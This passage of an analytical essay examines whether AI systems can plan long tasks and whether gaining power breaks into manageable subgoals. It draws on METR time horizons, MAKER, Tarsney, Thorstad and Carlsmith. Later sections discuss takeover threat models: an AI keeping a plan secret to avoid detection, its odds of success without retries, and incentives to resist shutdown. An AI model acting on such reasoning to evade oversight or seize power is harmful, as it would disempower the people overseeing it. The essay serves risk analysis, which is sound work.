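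These results suggest that a model that fails at step 500 of a long task may have had a good plan but made a mistake in carrying it out. In that case, a better hierarchy would help mainly by making errors easier to find and correct.

### A million moves in the Tower of Hanoi

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used many small checks to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier tests had found that leading reasoning models usually solved it with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without the extended reasoning of o1 or GPT-5. It worked as follows:

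1. A new call to the model received the current arrangement of the disks, the previous move and a general strategy. It had to give the next move and the arrangement that would result.
2. The system threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more likely to be wrong.
3. It repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other.
4. It passed the winning arrangement to the next step, without the rest of the history.

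Suppose the model is right with probability p and every wrong vote goes to the same alternative. If the system needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

At p = 0.99, a lead of three reduces the error rate from one in 100 to about one in a million. The benefit over the whole puzzle is enormous:

| Reliability of each answer | No voting | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
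|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 34% | 99% |
| 99.9% | almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

With answers this reliable, reaching a lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes at each step. MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

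Dividing the task into single moves makes the voting practical. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% reliability per move, two answers would almost never agree, because each would probably contain several mistakes. The computation per move would rise by a factor of about 23,000, according to Meyerson and colleagues' formula.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. On the full puzzle, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. Repeated mistakes could be much more common in other tasks. If a model wrongly believes that cafés don't need a licence, it will probably give the same answer when asked a hundred times.

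MAKER also did very little planning. People defined the steps, chose how to describe the disks, and put the strategy in every prompt. The models often suggest that strategy when nobody supplies one, but the experiment did not require them to. A short computer program can solve the puzzle exactly. The run therefore shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long plan if someone has already divided it into simple steps.

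Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test whether models can also divide up the problem. In a preliminary version, some calls to the model proposed ways to split a problem in two, and others voted on the proposals. The researchers report promising results for multiplying large numbers, where the right way to divide the work is well known. They also ask whether some important problems can't be divided this way, or would take too much computation to divide, but their experiments don't answer this.

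### How long a task can AI systems complete?

METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent has a 50% *time horizon* of two hours if it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts two hours. METR estimates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks. The agent may take much more or less time than the experts.

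Time horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The last estimate has a wide confidence interval, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, discusses a later estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos. He objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the horizon for 80% success is much shorter.

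METR has had to revise its tests as models improved. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

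These weaknesses matter for hierarchical planning because an agent has to judge which subgoals are worth pursuing. Running a test can show whether a piece of code works, but finding out whether a research direction was a good choice may take months. Reinforcement learning therefore gets a quick, reliable signal about code and a slow, unclear one about research directions. However, designing an evaluation that satisfies specialists is hard, and failing at it doesn't show that models would choose poor subgoals for more ordinary work.

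Even within software, test tasks are simpler than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limitations that METR had described: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks carry heavy penalties for mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also notes that its original tasks all involved software engineering or research, although AI ability varies a great deal between kinds of work.

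Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in real research work than the benchmark suggests. The length of OpenAI's internal tasks that AI could complete with 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results predicted. This is good evidence against applying the benchmark's figures directly to real projects, but two companies' records of their own work don't show how AI would perform elsewhere.

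The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures long tasks by the number of steps instead. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. According to a blog post by the vendor Tech Jack Solutions, which describes the figures as only partly verified, Claude Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts in April 2026 and six of ten in May. GPT-5.5 completed them in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

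### Why longer tasks don't show better planning

Greater reliability could produce the same growth in these results even if AI systems have not become better at planning in large steps. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing during each minute of human work. If that chance is about 0.63%, the agent has a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Reducing it to 0.10% extends the horizon to about 12 hours, even if the agent plans exactly as before.

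The same applies to the simulated network attack. If its 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, an agent that completed three attempts in ten would succeed at 96.3% of the steps it tried. It would need to succeed at 98.4% of them to complete six attempts in ten.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced METR's measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, along with improvements in logical reasoning and tool use. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to the software around the models, such as programs that run code and check the results. Better subgoals may also have helped, since someone who reasons well often divides a problem well, but the time horizon doesn't measure their effect separately.

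Human working time is also a poor guide to how much search a task needs. Checking 700 similar invoices might take a person 12 hours but require almost no planning, while a difficult scheduling puzzle might take one hour but require comparing a huge number of combinations. An agent that can check the invoices but can't solve the puzzle has a long horizon and may still be poor at search.

Researchers could measure how much hierarchical planning contributes by testing the same model on the same tasks, both by having it write an abstract plan and then refine it and by having it choose one action at a time. Both versions would need the same tools, the same chances to correct mistakes and the same total computation. A model that chose one action at a time might still use subgoals internally, as the action-predicting models in Kobayashi and colleagues' experiments did, so the researchers would also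 have to look for subgoals in the model's activations.

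## Whether acquiring power breaks down into manageable subgoals

Suppose the shopkeeper's café does well, and she decides to build a chain that sells most of the takeaway coffee in the country. This would give her considerable lawful power over suppliers, landlords and rivals. If opening one café takes 400 primitive actions, opening a thousand takes 400,000, and no planner could compare whole sequences of that length.

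Yet her abstract plan is short. Each year she uses her profits and a bank loan to double the number of cafés, and after ten years she has 1,024. She can fill in the step "open a café" with methods she already has, and she can decide later which street the 700th will be on. The full sequence of actions is long, but it is repetitive enough to describe briefly, just as 20 macro definitions can describe a million actions.

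The number of actions is therefore less likely to defeat her plan than a rival who outbids her for premises, a competition authority that blocks her next purchase because of her growth, or her own misjudgment of what a large loan will do to the business. An AI seeking far more power would face the same problems, and many more people would try to stop it.

### Why the subgoals may be easy to find

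Instrumental convergence suggests that a planner could easily find useful subgoals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as its most prominent advocates. Their list of useful intermediate goals includes staying alive, keeping one's final goals unchanged, and gaining resources and information. If Anyone Builds It's *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals* illustrates the idea with deliberately unrealistic final goals, such as calculating digits of pi. We may be unable to predict a very capable AI's final goals, but more computers would help with calculating pi and with many other goals.

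Some alignment researchers argue that a highly capable AI would probably be good at gaining resources. Their argument starts from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which state that every method does equally well on average across all conceivable tasks. A calculator, for example, does well on a test that awards a point for each correct sum but badly on one that deducts a point. General intelligence is possible because real tasks are not spread evenly across all conceivable tasks. They share many subtasks, so a method that handles a common subtask is useful for many of them. Gaining resources is one of these common subtasks. People would also want an AI to be good at it, since an AI that can earn money is more useful than one that can't.

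One critic replied that general intelligence depends on the world's simplicity rather than on shared subtasks. The critic's example was that factoring large numbers and playing Go share no subgoals, but expecting simple patterns would help an agent do both. A defender answered that people use quite different methods for the two tasks, and that both need computing power, which is a resource.

Learning a routine for a subtask is worth the effort only if the subtask comes up often. Earning £10,000 is part of a great many plans, so an agent can find plenty of examples and reuse what it learns. Few plans involve taking over a national market, and fewer still involve taking over a country. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to have efficient routines for getting moderate amounts of money, information and help, but a much weaker reason to expect them to have one for the last stages of a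 takeover.

A related argument is that people plan in stages rather than by comparing complete plans. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket finds a free hour in her calendar, chooses the shop nearest to where she will be, and later remembers that frozen food has to get home quickly. Like ABSTRIPS, she ignores most of the conditions at first and adds them as she goes.

Starting with the calendar would also help her plan a holiday or a dental appointment, because her time is scarce whatever she wants to do with it. Such useful rules tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Physics, the law and a limited bank balance constrain nearly every plan, so an agent can apply much of what it learns about working within them for one goal to another. It can also store solutions to recurring subproblems. If it pursues 100 goals with ten subproblems each, but only 50 of the subproblems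 are distinct, it needs 50 searches instead of 1,000.

Training may favour a general search procedure for the same reason. A route planner can find its way from Los Angeles to Seattle by first using the same procedure to find a route to Sacramento. A network that can apply one procedure to any subgoal needs fewer parameters than one with a separate procedure for each, and training tends to favour compact solutions. No one expects such a procedure to solve every problem efficiently, since some are NP-hard.

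If this is right, an AI that had learned to plan for harmless goals would already have much of what it needed to plan how to acquire power. But its rules would reflect the environment it learned them in, so they might not work when people resist. For example, a shopkeeper who has dealt only with landlords looking for a tenant has learned little about dealing with landlords who want to keep her out.

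### Leaving the rest of the plan for later

An agent may not need a complete plan for gaining great power. If it can't see how to achieve its goal directly, it can improve its position and leave the next decision to its later self, who will know more and have more resources. Some researchers argue that all the usual instrumental goals are examples of this. Money, information and survival all make an agent's later self better at making and carrying out plans. Someone who looks up from her phone as she approaches a door is doing the same thing, because she will then be able to see the handle and decide where to put her hand.

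This can save as much search as dividing a plan into short segments, because the planner never has to look more than a few steps ahead.

An agent could gain power step by step whether we treat better planning or more resources as the more fundamental goal. Critics have pointed out that choosing planning is somewhat arbitrary, because resources and planning help each other.

A more serious problem is that the agent has to recognise a better position without knowing the rest of the plan. An agent that follows its five-step empowerment will stay in a large room even if a corridor leads to a much larger hall. An agent can gain power with very little planning as long as each improvement is obvious. Otherwise, it has to search further ahead or already know something about what lies there.

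### Ranking positions by power

Tarsney has formally studied how often one position is clearly more powerful than another. He describes a position by the *lotteries* an agent can choose from in it, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. He considers an agent with random goals. The process that generates the goals must not favour any particular outcome or rule out any set of preferences, except that the agent must prefer some outcomes to others. The agent always chooses the lottery with the highest *expected utility*, the probability-weighted average of how much it values the outcomes.

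Tarsney defines four ways in which one position can give an agent more power than another:

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely an agent with random goals is to choose it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and more | More likely than not |
| All those lotteries, and the ability to shift the probabilities slightly in any direction from each of them | Almost certain |
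| Every lottery the other offers, and more, once we swap some outcomes for others | At least as likely as the alternative |
| The ability to shift the probabilities in any direction, once we swap some outcomes for others | More likely than not |

With £20,000, the shopkeeper can do everything she could do with £10,000, because she can leave the extra money in the bank. This fits the first definition. But Tarsney accepts that most choices involve trade-offs. If she spends the £20,000 on a second café, she gains some options and loses others, so neither position includes all the options of the other.

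Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the rest at 1/12 each. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it wants:

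| What the agent wants | It can rule one outcome out | It can make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 100% | 92% |
| Only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent prefers the first position if it is easy to please and the second if it is hard to please, so we can't predict its choice without knowing which kind it is.

This limits what an observer can predict, but the agent knows its own goals and could compare the two positions by expected utility. However, calculating expected utility may require the long search that the agent was trying to avoid. If a bounded planner uses power as a rough guide instead, it will face the same limit as the observer.

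The gaps matter less when absolute power is within reach. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position is better for any goal, and Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If a future AI had a good chance of getting such power, we could be more confident that it would be tempted to try, unless the attempt required great sacrifices or the AI expected to do very well without it. In a world where many agents hold power and none can dominate, he thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI will do. A planner that gains power one step at a time has to make most of its decisions long before near-absolute power is available, when power is a much less reliable guide to which option best serves its goal.

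### Filling in steps that other people resist

Unlike a landlord who simply refuses the shopkeeper's offer, a rival chain might be trying to ruin her business. Angelic planning treats an abstract step as workable if the planner can find at least one way to fill it in, because the planner makes all the choices. If a rival makes some of those choices, the step is certain to work only if the planner can respond successfully to everything the rival might do. This makes the downward refinement property, the guarantee that every abstract solution can be filled in, much harder to satisfy.

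If a rival has five possible responses in each of ten rounds, the shopkeeper would have to prepare for almost ten million sequences of responses to plan everything in advance. If she waits to see each response before planning the next round, she has to deal with only ten. This works as long as every response leaves her able to continue, but it fails if one bankrupts her and she could have prevented that only by acting several rounds earlier.

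People do gain power despite opposition, as when a company comes to dominate its market or a politician wins an election. Other people also welcome many of the steps toward power. Landlords want tenants and suppliers want large customers, so an agent that offers good terms may meet little resistance for a long time.

However, these successes come from many attempts. If 10,000 people try to build a dominant firm and ten succeed, bounded planners can do it, but each had only a one-in-1,000 chance on average. Part of the difference between the ten and the rest may be luck or timing, which an agent can't reproduce by planning well.

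Opponents can also plan in large steps, and they can learn. A routine that worked for the first 50 cafés may stop working once a rival has studied it, so a stored skill is less dependable in a contest than in the Tower of Hanoi, where the rules never change. Instrumental convergence helps opponents too. If most routes to power pass through the same few subgoals, such as getting more money or computing power, opponents know which ones to guard.

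### When one gain makes the next harder

Many of the subgoals involved in gaining power seem to be serialisable, meaning that an agent can achieve them one after another without undoing earlier ones. In this respect, growing a chain of cafés is easier to plan than solving a Rubik's Cube, where later moves often disturb the parts already solved. Opening the 50th café doesn't usually close the 49th, and the profits from both help to pay for the 51st.

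But each gain can also provoke opposition to the next. The competition authority may let the shopkeeper buy a rival when she has 10% of the market but refuse when she has 40%. She could avoid this by buying the rival earlier, just as putting C on the table first resolves the Sussman anomaly. But she can't do this if she needs the profits from her larger share to pay for the purchase.

The effect of opposition depends on whether she can try again after a failure. Suppose the chance of doubling the number of cafés is 95% in the first year and then changes by equal amounts with each doubling:

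| Chance that a doubling succeeds | Chance of ten successes in a row | Average attempts needed if she can retry |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 95% to 99.5% | 76% | 10.3 |
| Stays at 95% | 60% | 10.5 |
| Falls from 95% to 50% | 3% | 14.4 |

If growing opposition reduces her chances to 50% by the end, she will almost certainly fail at least once. But if she can retry and each attempt takes a year, she can expect to finish in about 14 years. An AI that tried to take control against people's wishes might not get a second attempt, because people could shut it down after the first failure. Without retries, the same odds at each stage would give it a 3% chance of completing them all.

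The AI could try to avoid opposition by acting in secret, but secrecy makes the steps depend on one another. If each action has a 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, the AI has a 37% chance of keeping the secret through 1,000 actions and less than a 1% chance of keeping it through 5,000. Any later action can reveal the plan, so the AI can't achieve secrecy as one subgoal and then ignore it while working on the others. The shopkeeper doesn't have this problem, because she can advertise that she is opening a café.

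More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering pizza who all like the same toppings and would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. When people want different things and won't defer to one another, he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous. An AI would therefore meet less opposition if its goals were compatible with people's, or if people wrongly believed they were.

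### Predicting results without the details

To choose between abstract steps, a planner has to predict their results before it has worked out the details. In reasoning about general-purpose search, the researchers argue that distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities and that noise wipes out the rest, which suggests that such predictions are often possible. For example, a frost in Brazil may damage thousands of coffee farms, but a shopkeeper who sells coffee needs to know only how it affects the price of beans.

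Averaging also makes some results predictable. Suppose 10,000 people pass a café each week, and each has an independent 20% chance of coming in. The shopkeeper can't tell who will, but she can expect about 2,000 customers, and about 95% of the time the number will be within 80 of that. The prediction fails when something affects everyone at once. If a rival opens next door and reduces each person's chance to 10%, she loses about half her customers, however many people pass the café.

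An agent that gains power makes this second kind of event more likely, because large rivals and governments start to respond to the agent. Barak and Edelman argue that skill at predicting such events brings little advantage at long horizons. Savings would be useful whatever happened, but the agent would find it much harder to predict whether a particular move, such as funding an election candidate, would increase its influence overall.

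Plans that mainly build up general resources are therefore easier to make at an abstract level than plans that depend on a series of particular reactions. A lawful firm can achieve a lot by building up resources. Taking control of a country would probably also require planning around particular reactions, at least near the end, when many people would be responding to the agent's every move. Hierarchical planning saves the least computation on that part of the plan, though this doesn't make such a plan impossible to find.

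### Being useful and being pursued

An agent that could find a workable plan for gaining power might still not want to follow it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- *Goal realisation:* some things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- *Goal pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
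- *Catastrophic goal pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophic risk needs the third claim, but he finds that the argument's defenders mostly support the first.

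One common defence starts from the difficulty of giving an AI exactly the right goals. Thorstad agrees that some errors are likely but says many would be harmless. An AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but this would not lead it to disempower anyone. He argues that existing examples of misdirected training fall well short of establishing the third claim. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake, but it was a very simple system that had no information about anything outside its game.

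He also asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what an AI would do partway through a long task when nobody has pointed out the moral problem.

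Other defences rely on mathematical theorems, including Turner and colleagues' result that optimal policies tend to seek POWER, their measure of how well an agent could pursue a range of goals. Thorstad objects that seeking power in this sense is compatible with wanting to benefit humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better if it keeps its options open. One would need to know more about the agent's goals to show that it would disempower people.

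Thorstad also questions how goals are counted in these theorems. An agent's rewards can be rearranged between states in many ways, and the theorems are about which choice most of these rearrangements favour. Shutdown usually leads to a single permanent state, while staying on leads to many, so most rearrangements favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent stays forever, doing something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements favour entering it.

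Thorstad has some sympathy for the reply that a clever agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. But if the agent treats a thousand such states much like one, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the original argument about shutdown has the same weakness.

In another example, Thorstad can help an old woman cross the street or rob her. He strongly prefers to help, but rearranging his values would produce someone who prefers robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most rearrangements favour a crime. This doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up to commit one.

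This criticism of counting is hard to answer, because training doesn't pick goals at random. But training could still lead to power-seeking in other ways. Money, information and survival are useful in so many tasks that an agent may learn to value them for their own sake. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals either, but says that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad's objections weaken the case that AI systems will seek catastrophic power, but give little reason to be confident that they won't.

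### When a takeover would be worth attempting

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and its search must include plans for a takeover. It must care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. If it only wants to fetch a coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes a year would not help. Finally, its incentives must favour the attempt.

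The condition about search matters most for a bounded planner. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that someone who wants a coffee probably never considers taking over the world to make sure of getting it. She would immediately reject the idea if she did, so it isn't worth considering. In other cases, an AI might overlook a takeover plan that it would have chosen if it had considered it. Its limited search would then protect people, but that protection could disappear if the AI got more computing time or someone suggested the plan.

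The incentives depend on how well the AI expects to do without a takeover, how much it would gain from a successful one, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how strongly it objects to the necessary means, such as lying or killing. Suppose it values success at 100 and failure at 0. It should make the attempt only if its chance of success, multiplied by 100, exceeds the value it expects without a takeover. If it dislikes the means enough to reduce the value of success to 80, it needs a better chance:

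| Value the AI expects without a takeover | Chance of success needed if it has no objection to the means | Chance needed if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 60 | 60% | 75% |
| 90 | 90% | No chance is high enough |

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on assuming that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If it were almost certain to succeed, it might try even when it expected to do well without taking over. If it had many routes, it could also choose one that avoided whatever it objected to. If success is less certain and there are few routes, whether it tries depends much more on the details of its goals and circumstances.

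He similarly argues that few people have good reason to devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argued that a takeover could be easy and still not be worthwhile. An AI might become very rich through trade and compromise, and force would have to gain it enough beyond that to be worth using. Another reader replied that an AI could also gain control legally, for example through persuasion or lobbying. In the shopkeeper's chain, for example, each lawful step can be attractive on its own, and she never has to decide whether to attempt a takeover.

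Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, thinks AI systems will probably have the planning ability and long-term motives needed to seek power by default. Whether their incentives favour doing so depends partly on how easy a takeover is and how well people can control them. Better hierarchical planning would make an attempt more attractive by raising its chance of success. People can make it less attractive by closing off routes to power or giving AI systems good alternatives.

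### Subgoals that leave other subgoals alone

Planning with subgoals may also encourage restraint. Suppose someone wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. She won't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she has to buy cocoa first, and while she does, she has to keep the oven intact and the eggs unbroken. Some alignment researchers conclude that subgoals come with constraints that final goals lack, because reaching one subgoal must not make the others much harder.

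The constraints are broader in a restaurant, where several cooks work at once and nobody knows what the next customer will order. A cook who uses some eggs should put the rest where the others will find them. Nearly every dish needs clean plates and counter space, so a cook who keeps these available will rarely get in anyone's way. On this view, instrumental convergence can be a reason to share resources instead of seizing them.

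The same researchers suggest building an AI that has no final goal and treats everything it does as a subgoal. They hope it would avoid obstructing other people's plans and make its own actions easy to understand. Such behavior would come close to *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown.

The commenter Raelifin objected that the cooks cooperate because they all want the restaurant to succeed. Similarly, the shopkeeper has good reason to stop her cafés from taking one another's customers, but not to stop them from taking a rival's. Raelifin predicted that an AI with only instrumental goals would fill the universe with batteries, computers and robots. A defender of the proposal replied that the AI would build these things only where they didn't interfere with other goals, and would make them easy for others to use. That reply depends on the AI giving weight to other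 people's subgoals, but an AI could coordinate its own subgoals without doing so.

Constraints of this kind are also hard to set at the right strength. Closing a restaurant for a month to enlarge it stops every cook from working, though it may help them all later. An AI that could never disrupt a subgoal could not do this, while an AI that could disrupt subgoals for later benefits might use the same reasoning to justify a takeover. Raelifin preferred an agent that answers to a particular person, and stops to ask them when an action looks unusually hard to reverse.
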